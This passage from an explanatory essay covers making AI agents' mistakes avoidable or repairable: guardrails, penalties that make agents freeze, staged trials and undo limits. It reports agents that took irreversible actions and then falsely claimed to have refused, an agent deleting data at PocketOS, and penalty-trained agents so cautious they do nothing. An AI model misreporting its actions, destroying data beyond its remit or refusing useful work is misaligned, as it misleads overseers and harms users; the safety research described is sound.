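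One proposed use of a Scientist AI is as a guardrail for AI agents. For example, if the robot in charge of the cellar float were sure that the float only registered the water level, a Scientist AI could warn it that the float might control the inlet valve. The warning would help an agent with a perfect reward function by correcting its false confidence.

However, the guardrail must generate a theory that includes the valve. Otherwise, it can be uncertain about all its theories and still miss the danger. Bengio and colleagues are also mainly concerned with agents that deceive people or pursue the wrong goals. Their paper is a research proposal, so it doesn't show how many unforeseen effects such a system would catch.

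### An agent that does nothing useful

Each of these methods can make an agent too cautious. When Turner and colleagues increased the penalty enough in SafeLife, the agent stopped moving. They had to start with a small penalty and raise it slowly, because an agent that faces a large one too early may avoid it by doing nothing. Where new cells kept appearing, an agent trained with a cruder penalty for every changed cell wandered about and usually earned no reward.

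Cohen and Hutter cite 2003 experiments by Gaskett in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good. An agent that plans for the worst conceivable result of every action will often find that every action might end in disaster, so it has no reason to prefer the sensible ones.

Designers can adjust an agent's caution over time. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, raise the penalty after a harmful action and lower it after harmless ones. This works only if the agent and its surroundings survive the harmful action. *AgentAbstain* (2026) treats the decision as a trade-off between acting wrongly and abstaining wrongly, and tests whether language-model agents refrain from acting when they should. Some agents carried out an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused.

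### Making mistakes repairable from outside

Safeguards outside the agent don't depend on its beliefs or on its account of what it did. If the owners build a ramp over the cellar steps, their robot loses 7 points for choosing the wrong door instead of losing points forever. At PocketOS, a token with narrower permissions would have blocked the deletion, and backups on a separate volume, or a week's delay before deletions became final, would have let people reverse it. People can put these measures in place without predicting which mistake the agent will make.

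A staged trial limits the damage in a similar way. Suppose an agent wants to change the settings on 10,000 servers, and the change would unexpectedly break one in ten. If the agent changes 20 servers first, it has an 88% chance of seeing at least one failure and will probably break only about two. If the change would break one server in a hundred, the chance of seeing a failure falls to 18%.

Repair is harder than it looks, however. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring something exactly:

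- Someone or something must have recorded the earlier state in full.
- Whoever has to restore it must be able to do so without another person's help.
- Nobody outside may have seen the change or acted on it.

The last condition rules out undoing a leak, because deleting a message doesn't make its readers forget it. Undoing even a private change can cause trouble. In one test, an agent added a table to a database and another user then added a row to it. Removing the table returned the database to its original state but destroyed the other user's work. In tests on text files, restoring the whole earlier version also erased later edits. A more careful method preserved later edits in separate paragraphs and left overlapping edits for someone to resolve.

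Someone also has to decide which actions are reversible. *POLAR* (2026) automates part of this by looking for actions that would reverse or compensate for a proposed one, and it gives a score of zero to effects outside the system. Waghmare and Sufi instead sorted 536 software tools into five classes in advance. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the ratings with AI assistance, he agreed with only 75 and placed 67 in a more serious class. The review wasn't independent, but the disagreement shows that calling an action reversible is a prediction that people can get wrong.

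Asking for approval whenever an action is hard to undo also takes time. Waghmare and Sufi applied such a rule to recordings of 1,209 harmless jobs done by an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The rule would have interrupted them 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per job. Designers can reduce the interruptions by saving a copy before each change, but only for changes that a copy can reverse.

Backups, delays and trials also work only if the harm appears while someone can still undo it. A trial of CFCs in twenty refrigerators would have gone well for years and given the manufacturer no reason to stop.
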